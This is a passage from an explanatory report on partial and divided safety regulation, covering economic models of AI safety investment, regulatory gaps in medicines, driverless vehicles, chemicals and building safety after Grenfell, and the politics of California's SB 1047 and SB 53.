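A rule on both firms makes the agreement enforceable. In this example, the two minimums require the maker to supply 0.50 and the specialist another 0.50, which gives the highest total profit. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that both firms gain if the regulator raises the maker's level slightly above what the maker would have chosen and raises the final level by twice as much. They suggest this is one reason companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry. That is plausible, although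 a company may also want rules that burden its competitors.

The full model adds performance, and a firm may find it expensive to improve performance and safety together. The firms may then divide the work. When only the specialist faces a safety rule, the maker concentrates on performance and leaves safety to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the two-part game by computer, varying the rules and the split of revenue. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired, while rules that put roughly equal demands on the two firms could benefit both.

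### A model with competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a newer model in which regulation does not backfire. One provider supplies a general-purpose AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost the firms money, for example when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

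Each firm in this model has a target level of safety, which depends on what accidents cost it and how expensive training is. It pays for whatever the provider has not already supplied:

firm's investment = max(0, target − provider's contribution).

Suppose the target is 100 and the provider contributes 60, so each firm adds 40. If the provider contributed only 30, each firm would add 70. A legal minimum of 80 for the finished product changes nothing, because firms would reach 100 whatever the provider contributed. A minimum of 120 makes each firm add 60, and the provider contributes at least as much as before.

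Without a rule, the specialist in Laufer's model adds the same 0.25 however much the maker has done. The maker therefore knows that any cut in its own work will carry through to the final product and reduce sales. A weak rule removes this deterrent by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms make up the difference even without a rule, so a weak rule has no such deterrent to remove.

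The timing of the negotiations matters too. Laufer's firms agree on the split before anyone invests, so the maker's share doesn't fall if it delivers a less safe model. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, when the firms can see what they are buying. They would pay less for a less safe model because it would cost them more to fix.

Tsoy still finds that the provider may do too little safety work. This work benefits every firm that uses the model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The firms would pay more if they could act together, but each negotiates separately. A moderate minimum safety standard for the provider can therefore raise the industry's total profit as well as safety, much as the rule on both firms does in Laufer's model. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

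Which model is the better guide to weak rules depends on whether firms that adapt an AI model would fix its faults without a legal duty. A travel agency that loses customers over bad advice would probably fix them if it could. A small firm that cannot see how the AI model was trained may not know that the provider has cut back.

Both models make some generous assumptions. They treat safety as a quantity that the regulator can measure and enforce perfectly, and they assume that safety benefits firms financially, through higher revenue in one model and fewer costly accidents in the other. Both have a single provider, so no specialist can switch to an AI model from a company outside the rule. Both also let firms downstream add safety that the provider left out. That may be realistic for rude or inaccurate answers, but it is much less so for a dangerous ability that the provider built into the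 AI model. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In Laufer's model, firms care about harm only as far as it affects revenue, so the model poorly describes a disaster whose victims are not customers.

### Leaving firms out on purpose

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that it can be better to regulate only some of the firms in an industry. They call this partial-industry regulation, and its purpose is to make the covered and uncovered firms discipline each other.

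Capping one company's price can also hold down the price of an unregulated competitor. Suppose two companies each spend 10 to serve a customer and would charge 16 without regulation. If a regulator caps one company's price at 11, the other cannot charge much more than 11 without losing its customers, provided the regulated company has room for them.

The unregulated company limits the damage that a bad regulator can do. If the regulated company persuades the regulator that it needs to charge 15, its competitor can charge 14 and take its customers, which also shows that the claim about costs was false. If the regulator sets the limit at 9 by mistake, the regulated company loses money, but customers can still buy from the competitor. A rule for the whole industry offers neither protection. American long-distance telephone service worked somewhat like this after 1984, when the government continued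 to regulate AT&T's prices but left its smaller competitors largely unregulated.

On this view, leakage can be useful. If the FSA demanded too much capital from British banks, the foreign branches kept some worthwhile businesses supplied with credit. Uncovered firms also give researchers a comparison group, which they lacked for INPO.

The argument is strongest for prices, because customers notice a price and pay it themselves. When they move to the cheaper company, they put pressure on the one that charges more. This pressure works less well for safety if customers cannot judge the danger, and it can make safety worse if someone else would suffer the harm. A factory that saves money by polluting a river can undercut a cleaner competitor, and its customers have no reason to object. Competition from the uncovered firm then pushes the covered one to cut its precautions as far as the law allows.

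## Gaps between the parties: medicines, vehicles, chemicals and buildings

Gaps can also open when several authorities could deal with a danger but each waits for another to do it. Or several may act, but each takes less care because it counts on the others. Both problems can arise without any firm moving its business outside a rule, and both occur in American rules on medicines, vehicles and chemicals and in British rules on buildings.

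### Why regulators wait

Buzbee, the legal scholar who defends regulatory floors, uses the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that several authorities could tackle but none is clearly responsible for. Each regulator does too little because the others share the blame, much as herders on a common pasture graze too many animals because the damage is shared.

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster, after which the agencies at fault would lose a total of 100 in budgets and reputation. Any one agency could remove the hazard, but the expense and political trouble of doing so would be equivalent to a loss of 6. An agency with sole responsibility expects to lose 10 if it does nothing, so it acts. If four agencies share the responsibility equally, each expects to lose only 2.5, so none of them acts, although they would be better off by a total of 4 if one did.

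Buzbee adds that a regulator cannot control the others, whose decisions may make its rule ineffective. If those decisions meant the agency's measure would work only half the time, spending 6 would save just 5, even for an agency that expected to take all the blame. There is also little credit to win.

Some theories of regulation predict the opposite, that agencies will eagerly take on new problems to gain money and power. An agency has good reason to act quickly when a problem is in the news and it can claim the credit alone. Buzbee's account fits better where the harm is spread thinly and legal authority is fragmented. The account is hard to test, though, because a regulator that is waiting for others to act looks much like one that has judged the risk too small to regulate.

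### Why two checkers may be little better than one

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this might make the sites less secure. Guards may do less because they expect colleagues to cover for them, which he calls social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may run greater risks, which he calls overcompensation. He also warned of common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers.

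If two inspectors each catch 90 per cent of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a tenth of a tenth, or 1 per cent. If each shirks because he relies on the other, and catches only 70 per cent, they miss 9 per cent.

| Inspectors | Each one catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One, careful | 90% | 10% |
| Two, both careful | 90% | 1% |
| Two, one careful and one lax | 90% and 70% | 3% |
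| Two, both lax | 70% | 9% |
| Two, both careful, with half of each one's misses hidden from both | 90% | 5.3% |

Two lax inspectors therefore do hardly better than one careful inspector. If each catches less than about 68 per cent of faults, they do worse. In the last row, careful inspectors trust the same misleading records, as the NRC and INPO did at Davis-Besse, and more than five times as many faults get through as when the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated.

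An inspector can sensibly do less if his colleague is careful. Suppose that catching 90 per cent of faults instead of 70 is worth the extra work only if it stops at least 4 more faults in every 100. An inspector working alone would stop 20 more. Alongside a careful colleague who catches 90 per cent, he would stop only 2 more, because the colleague would catch the other 18 anyway, so he can reasonably skip the extra work. But if the colleague is lax and catches only 70 per cent, the extra work would stop 6 more faults, and he should do it. Harm occurs when both inspectors are lax because each wrongly believes the other is careful.

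Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that extra guards might backfire, but not how often they do. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites interviews suggesting that larger guard forces had other side effects at some American plants after 2001, such as leaving guards feeling less valued. He still thinks extra guards could help substantially, and notes that Sagan accepts that the argument calls only for careful thought about guard numbers.

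### Medicines: a doctor with too little evidence

Congress meant to leave doctors free to prescribe approved drugs "off-label", for uses the FDA has not approved. During hearings on the bill that became the 1938 drug statute, doctors worried that it would interfere with their work, and Senator Royal Copeland assured them that it would not. The protection is less explicit than many people suppose, because the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) forbids interference with a practitioner's authority to prescribe any legally marketed device but does not mention drugs. The Drug and Device Law Blog describes plaintiffs' attempts to extend it to drugs. For drugs, the limit on the FDA rests on the statute's scope and history.

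The doctor must therefore manage the remaining risk, often without good evidence. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford compared 160 common drugs with the diagnoses for which American doctors prescribed them in 2001. About 21 per cent of use was off-label, and 73 per cent of that had little or no scientific support. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 15 per cent of all use was both unapproved and poorly supported.

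The proportions varied widely. Off-label use made up 83 per cent of all use of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and 81 per cent for amitriptyline, an older antidepressant. Only 4 per cent of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support. These figures are 25 years old, and current ones may differ.

The freedom to prescribe off-label has a good defence. A Dartmouth (2006) press release on the study points out that a doctor may need to allow for a patient's sensitivities, avoid a dangerous interaction with another drug, or try something new after the approved drugs have failed. For someone who is severely ill, the possible benefit may justify the added risk. A treatment with poor evidence may also still work. In 2002 the FDA approved gabapentin for lingering pain after shingles, a use that would have been off-label the year before.

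That defence shows why doctors should make the choice, but not who should find out whether the treatment works. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can't easily tell a drug's effect from a natural recovery. The manufacturer could pay for a trial, but it has less reason to if doctors already prescribe the drug without one, or if the patent has expired and competitors would share the benefit of a new approval. The ban on companies directly promoting off-label uses limits the harm from bad evidence but doesn't produce better evidence.

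Caleb Alexander, who helped to survey what doctors know about approved uses, said in UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* that many off-label uses lack good support and that doctors need new ways to find the evidence. To measure off-label prescribing, Radley and his colleagues relied on a continuing survey of doctors run by IMS Health, a marketing company that served the drug industry.

### Vehicles: when the driver is software

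American law divides road safety between the vehicle and the driver. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. States test and license drivers, and punish dangerous ones. This division works while a person is driving, but when software takes over, the quality of the driving becomes a feature of the vehicle. Federal standards include no test of how well a vehicle drives itself, and an ordinary state driving test is designed for a human.

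When a human driver fails to stop for a school bus, the state can issue a fine and eventually take away the licence, which removes one bad driver from the road. With self-driving software, a whole fleet may share the same fault. Cars from Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. A recall can correct every car at once, which no state could do with human drivers, but it comes only after the fault has appeared on public roads.

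States have filled part of the gap. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) counts 34 different state laws. Some states require tests or permits, while others forbid vehicles to operate without a driver, according to the lawyer Adam Raviv in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). San Francisco took its concerns about Waymo to the federal government after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026).

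NHTSA has begun moving towards testing the driving itself. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and develop tests of them. He hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA's agenda gave October 2026 as the date for the first step, a request for public comment.

The agency is also removing rules that assume a human driver. It proposed in June to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles and in October to ease some lighting rules, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Morrison says the performance requirements will stay, so a car without a pedal would still have to brake properly. Even so, NHTSA could make driverless vehicles easier to sell before it has a test of how they drive.

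The old division between vehicle and driver is now a division between committees in Congress. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) explains that one House committee handles the operation of commercial trucks and another handles the design of all vehicles. Two federal agencies carry out the resulting rules. Each committee has worked on its own bill.

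The design committee's bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to certify a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would also override state restrictions. A subcommittee passed it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, but the full committee had not taken it up by late May. If Congress overrode state permits before a federal standard took effect, there might be a period when no government examined the software before it went on the road.

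The other committee approved rules for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2 in May, as part of a $580 billion roads bill called the BUILD America 250 Act. The rules would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would have to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. If the truck can drive without human help, the manufacturer would also take on the duties that the law now gives the driver. The bill is an unusually clear example of partial regulation because it specifies who must drive safely but, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, leaves liability for crashes to the courts under existing law.

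The House never voted on the bill. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted that Congress would extend the existing roads law, which expires on 11 December 2026, and leave a long-term bill to the Congress that meets in January. According to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026), campaigners want Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, to abandon the bill, but he has said he won't start from scratch. For now, whether anyone tests the software before it carries passengers or freight depends largely on the state.

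### Chemicals: dangers on neither list

Two federal agencies have rules to prevent explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the EPA protects people nearby. Under both sets of rules, a plant that holds enough of a listed chemical has to analyse what could go wrong and manage the danger. A plant that uses only unlisted chemicals does not have these detailed duties, though its owner still has a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

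Lists of chemicals work badly for reactive hazards, which arise when a chemical breaks down violently or reacts with something else. A hundred chemicals can form 4,950 different pairs, and a pair that is safe when cold may explode when hot. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reports that OSHA's list included some chemicals that react on their own, but could not cover dangers that came from combinations or from the conditions of a particular process.

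The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, studied the problem in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). It found 167 serious accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither agency's rules covered, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. About 30 per cent happened at plants that used chemicals in bulk, whose operators might not consider themselves part of the chemical industry.

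These figures don't show how many lives a longer list would have saved. Many of the accidents involved chemicals the rules did cover, so coverage doesn't guarantee safety. The number of accidents is also uncertain because nobody kept a full record of them. This lack of data was one reason the study took two years, and the CSB asked for better reporting as well as wider rules.

The CSB can't change the rules, but it can make recommendations, and OSHA has to reply to them. OSHA first responded by doing more to make companies aware of the danger. In Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*, CSB chair Carolyn Merritt welcomed this work but insisted that OSHA had to revise the standard. OSHA later began consulting small businesses on possible changes. The CSB's *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet* still lists coverage of reactive chemicals among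 the changes the CSB wants.

In December 2020, eighteen years after the study, a dryer exploded at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia. The explosion killed a worker, and people nearby had to stay indoors. Neither agency's rules covered the drying process, and the company had no process safety programme of its own. According to the consultancy Primatech's summary of the CSB's investigation, the Board thought the gap in the rules had contributed to the accident.

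The CSB also concluded that OSHA and the EPA had not adequately considered reactive hazards when they drew up their lists. So the gap began as an oversight, not as a deliberately partial rule. But both agencies have known about it since 2002, and each could have narrowed it. This looks like Buzbee's regulatory commons, though the agencies may instead have left the gap open because a rule for combinations of chemicals is difficult to write, or because they doubted that the benefits would justify the cost to thousands of plants.

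### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread through the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed decades of government failure, careless construction firms and dishonest manufacturers (Housing Today, *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*).

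The Grenfell inquiry called the regulation of construction "too complex and fragmented". At the time of the fire, the housing department was responsible for building regulations and the official guidance on them, according to Civil Service World's *fire safety functions should be combined in one department*. The business department dealt with construction products and the Home Office with fire services. Councils and private inspectors checked building work, and commercial bodies tested and certified materials. Tresham (2026), in *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2*, notes evidence that no regulator had a "big picture view" of the system.

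The inquiry found the same confusion on the building project, where the people who chose the materials for the outer wall each thought somebody else was responsible for the materials' safety. Checks by several firms and a council inspector can give less protection than one careful check. For example, four independent checks that each catch only 40 per cent of faults let 13 per cent through. Dishonest manufacturers made this worse, since misleading information about a product can deceive everyone who relies on it.

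The British government has accepted in principle the inquiry's first recommendation, a single construction regulator. According to Mansbridge (2026), in *BSR To Be Brought Out Of HSE And Given Expanded Powers*, the government plans to combine twelve existing functions covering buildings, products and professions. It will build the new body from the Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament created after the fire and became a separate public body in January 2026.

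Progress since then has mostly been limited to consultation and proposed legislation. The government finished a consultation in March and published its response in July. It promised legislation "as soon as parliamentary time allows", with work to set up the regulator starting no earlier than 2028, eleven years after the fire, according to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation* (2026). Apps (2026) reports in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* that a separate bill to speed up the removal of dangerous cladding had reached a committee of MPs by November.

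The inquiry wanted the new regulator to test and certify products and issue certificates of compliance. According to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), it will do neither, because this would create a conflict of interest. The concern is reasonable, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would have to expose its own mistake to punish the manufacturer. Responsibility will therefore remain partly divided, and the government promises stronger oversight of the bodies that do this work.

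An independent panel has also proposed that developers no longer choose who inspects their buildings. An inspector who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to avoid displeasing that developer. Under the panel's plan, an independent system would assign inspectors according to the building's risk and the inspectors' competence. The government agrees with the panel's principles but has not settled the details.

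Merging regulators removes the temptation to wait for another one to act, but it doesn't make the merged regulator competent. The inquiry described the housing department as "poorly run, complacent and defensive". Shona Frame, a construction lawyer, warns in the International Bar Association's *Grenfell report* that a single regulator would need a huge increase in resources. Without those resources, the merged regulator could continue the same neglect.

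### What a workable division needs

These cases suggest four conditions for dividing a risk safely. Someone must be clearly responsible for each part, with the power and the information to control it. Someone must also check whether the boundaries between the parts still make sense.

| | Holder of the remaining risk | Powers | Information | Check on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label medicines | The doctor | Choice of treatment | Often weak evidence | Occasional outside research |
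| Driverless vehicles | Varies by state | Permits in some states; recalls after a fault | Crash reports, but no federal driving test | NHTSA and Congress, still at work |
| Reactive chemicals | Plant owners, under a general duty | OSHA and the EPA could widen their rules | No full record of accidents in 2002 | The CSB, which can only recommend |
| Cladding before the Grenfell fire | Unclear to those involved | Split among many bodies | No overall view | No effective check |

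Naming who is responsible is the easiest of the four options. In the example of the four agencies, making one agency solely responsible raises its expected loss from inaction from 2.5 to 10, which is enough to make it act. Naming who is responsible also helps the two inspectors, because each then knows whether he is the one expected to check carefully.

But making someone responsible achieves little unless they can do the job. The truck bill would give the driver's duties to the manufacturer, which can change the software. A doctor has full control over a prescription but can't run a clinical trial in his surgery, so someone else has to produce the evidence and pay for it. Those responsible for a building also need information from others about the products used in it. The British government wants common data standards so that this information stays with a product and reaches them, according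 to Inside Housing's *Government plans to legislate for ‘consistent’ data standards*.

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee safety. At Davis-Besse the NRC had clear responsibility, ample powers and inspectors on site, and still missed the corrosion. The conditions also come from a few cases that people studied largely because something had gone wrong. Divisions that work without incident attract less research, and some may not need a formal check on the boundary.

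Such a check matters most where technology changes quickly, because a sensible boundary can become a bad one even if it stays the same. The line between vehicle and driver worked well for decades, until software began to do some of the driving. Finding a gap is also easier than closing it. The CSB identified the gap in the chemical rules in 2002, but OSHA could meet its legal duty to the Board just by replying in writing. A legislature could require the regulator, within a fixed time, either to cover the risk or to name another body that has agreed to cover it.

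## Does a partial rule meet less political resistance?

Supporters of partial rules often accept gaps because they think a complete rule would never pass. Their argument has four premises:

1. Opposition grows with the number of firms a rule covers and with what it costs each of them.
2. A narrow rule divides its potential opponents, because the firms it spares have no reason to fight it.
3. Legislators can widen the rule later.
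4. The parties left holding the remaining risk do not object.

The closest thing to a test for AI comes from California, where the legislature passed two frontier AI bills by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 exactly a year later.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to switch off any model they controlled, and send their safety plans to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53, by contrast, relies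 mainly on disclosure.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of models costing at least $100 million to train | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Adopt safeguards, keep the ability to shut models down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| Liability | State could sue over harm or an imminent threat | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules, no new liability for harm |
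| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for a repeat | $1 million |
| Computing companies | Had to check their customers | Not covered |

Under SB 1047, a developer that used $100 million worth of computing to train a model could have faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. An early draft of SB 53 set the maximum fine at $10 million, and later amendments cut it to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

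The two bills would probably have covered much the same companies, apart from a few well-funded start-ups with little revenue. SB 53 was narrower mainly in what it required of companies. Comparing the bills therefore helps test whether lighter duties reduce opposition, but provides little evidence on whether covering fewer companies does.

SB 53's lighter duties did not win over all of SB 1047's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce claimed in its statement on the veto that SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation", and OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed the bill. A year later, Meta and OpenAI were among the most vocal opponents of SB 53, according to Government Technology, which also describes a late surge of lobbying money. Anthropic's position changed most clearly. It had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53, calling it a "trust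 but verify" approach, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

Legislators voted in much the same way on SB 1047 and SB 53. The first reported count in the California Assembly was 41 to 9 for SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and 45 to 7 for SB 53, according to the California Legislature (2025). The more important difference was that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53.

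SB 53's own history is a better comparison because the bill's author and the legislature stayed the same. In April 2025 the bill contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. Wiener then added the duties on developers. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a 29 to 8 vote when the bill returned to the Senate in September.

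Votes are a rough measure of political resistance, though. In July an Assembly committee voted 10 to 0 for a stricter version than the final one. It required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but Wiener later dropped that requirement.

### Why Newsom changed his answer

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected partly that the bill was too narrow. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards regardless of where they were used, even for basic tasks.

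SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers, so Newsom's worry about false security should have applied to it too. His complaint about strict standards applied much less, because SB 53's duties are light. Most likely, the lighter duties made narrow coverage acceptable to him, though he may also have changed his mind about the danger.

Other things had changed by then. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending transparency rules and whistleblower protections. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this report may have given Wiener the go-ahead to add such rules to SB 53. Newsom could now sign a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

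Developers had also made voluntary commitments by then. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning those commitments into law, so the bill required little new work from any company already keeping them. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate had voted down the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which removed the immediate threat that Congress would block California's legislation. Lighter duties probably helped SB 53, but nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have become law with the same experts behind it.

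### Few opponents can be strong opponents

Broad rules attract opposition from many groups. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attempts to pass comprehensive state AI laws have struggled against heavy resistance from technology and other businesses. But covering fewer firms does not always reduce resistance, because a few firms that each have a lot to lose are easier to organise than many firms that each have a little to lose. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups generally in 1965.

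Suppose a campaign against a rule costs 20 and cuts its chance of passing from 100 to 50 per cent. A broad rule would cost 1,000 firms 1 each. A campaign would save each firm 0.5 on average, so no firm would pay for one alone. A narrow rule would cost five firms 100 each. A campaign would save each of them 50 on average, so any one of them would pay for it alone. The narrow rule costs industry half as much in total, yet it is more likely to face a campaign.

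The result changes if a trade association can collect 0.02 from each of the 1,000 firms, enough to fund a campaign that saves each of them 0.5. Exempting small firms therefore reduces opposition most when they already have an association that would lobby for them. Frontier AI is close to the opposite case, since the few covered companies are rich enough to lobby alone.

Firms that a rule doesn't cover may still oppose it. More than a hundred start-ups signed a letter against SB 1047 organised by the investor Y Combinator. Few of them could have reached the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs, but many relied on models from companies that could. They might also have feared that the threshold would fall. Amendments proposed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have let a new state office change the definition of a covered model from 2027.

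This puts two of the premises in conflict. If an exempt firm thinks there is an even chance that the rule will later cover it, at a cost of 4, it expects to lose 2 and has a reason to oppose the rule now. The easier a rule is to widen, the less its exemptions reassure exempt firms. SB 53 makes widening harder. The state's technology department will recommend updates each year (California Governor's Office, 2025), but the legislature would have to enact them.

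A rule can also divide the firms it covers. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law requires them, while its less careful competitors lose more. That may be part of the reason Anthropic supported SB 53, although the company also campaigns for AI regulation on safety grounds. Firms divide this way only if the legal standard is close to what some of them already do, so a rule that requires little change is the most likely to divide them.

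### How drug law widened

American drug law began with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which banned false labels and adulterated drugs and made manufacturers disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol and opium. It did not require them to show that a drug was safe, so buyers had to judge that for themselves with the help of the label.

Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it was still before Congress in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold a new liquid form of an antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal officials could seize the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety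 before selling it.

The next large step came 24 years later. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was losing many of its provisions in committee. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The drug had never gone on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had rejected the company's evidence of safety. Within three months Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

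Thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 law had largely protected Americans from it. The disaster still led to a rule about effectiveness because Kefauver's bill, which included one, was already before Congress. In both cases, a disaster got an existing proposal passed, and that proposal determined what the new law covered.

Congress has also expanded drug law without a disaster to prompt it, as in 1951, when it defined by statute which drugs need a prescription. But the two largest expansions came 32 and 24 years after the laws they extended, and in the meantime people died from dangers that legislators already knew about. A sponsor who plans to add the rest later should expect to wait, and should leave a draft ready.

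### The exemption that grew its own defenders

In the early 1990s the FDA was planning tighter control of the health claims on dietary supplements such as vitamins and herbal products. Manufacturers and health-food shops urged their customers to protest, and Congress received an enormous number of letters. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 then classed supplements as a kind of food. Their makers do not have to prove them safe or effective before selling them. To remove one as unsafe, the FDA has to prove the danger. Companies generally have to notify the FDA before selling supplements with ingredients that were not on the market before the Act, but they do not need its approval.

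Congress kept the exemption despite reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from ephedra, a plant extract sold for weight loss. After those reports, the FDA proposed limits on ephedra in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004. Two years later Congress required supplement makers to report serious injuries, but it still did not require evidence of safety before sale.

By then the exempt industry was much larger. The FDA estimated in 2019 that supplements had grown from about 4,000 products and $4 billion in sales in 1994 to more than 50,000 products and $40 billion. An exemption creates companies that depend on it, and the longer it lasts, the more money and customers they have to help defend it. In 1938 and 1962, by contrast, Congress added duties for companies that federal law already covered.

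For frontier AI, the contrast suggests that adding duties for developers already covered by a rule will be easier than extending the rule to companies that have grown without being covered. This prediction is based on very few cases, and the supplement makers had an unusual advantage because their customers took the products every day and wanted to keep buying them.

### Does a small rule satisfy the demand for a larger one?

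Widening a partial rule also becomes harder if people conclude that the problem is solved, which was Newsom's concern about false security. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on a related effect among voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The experiments described voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental damage, then measured support for stricter government regulation. Even fairly modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

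The finding about whole industries is a problem for partial rules, because a law that binds every large developer could look just as complete. But a partial rule may suggest that companies won't behave without a law, whereas a voluntary programme suggests that they will. Also, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, not which laws passed.

Experiments on climate policy are closer to the case of partial rules, because they tested a weak measure that a government would adopt. When participants could choose only a carbon tax, 70 per cent supported it. Support fell to 55 per cent when they could also choose a scheme that enrolled households in renewable energy unless they opted out. A larger repeat of the experiment found a smaller drop, from 72 to 63 per cent, which could have been chance. Offering a similar scheme for pension saving had no effect on support for the carbon tax,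 so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies.

People trained in public policy also showed the effect. Among graduates of a policy school, 76 per cent supported the tax when asked about it first, but only 59 per cent did when asked about the energy scheme first. In another experiment, with ordinary participants who were asked about the scheme first, support for the tax was 60 per cent, but it was 72 per cent when the researchers explained how little the scheme would achieve. These choices were hypothetical, and a default on an electricity bill costs companies far less than a safety law does. Still, the effect of that explanation gives sponsors a reason to state publicly what their rule leaves out.

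By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced they had adopted a practice, public support for legally requiring it could increase. Their two studies covered practices such as cage-free egg production, and the effect depended on people's politics.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go further. Voluntary action may therefore make it easier to pass a law that requires the same action and harder to pass a stricter one. This explanation would fit SB 53, which turned voluntary commitments into law, but no experiment has tested it on AI.

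The public still seems to want AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government to private authority over AI, and safety to innovation. The survey did not compare people who had heard about a partial rule with people who had not, so it cannot show whether such rules make people complacent.

Partial measures can cause delay even when they don't make people complacent. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds, using an economic model, that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delay. If a danger grows quickly, a few years' delay could matter more than the savings.

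### Opposition from people who want more

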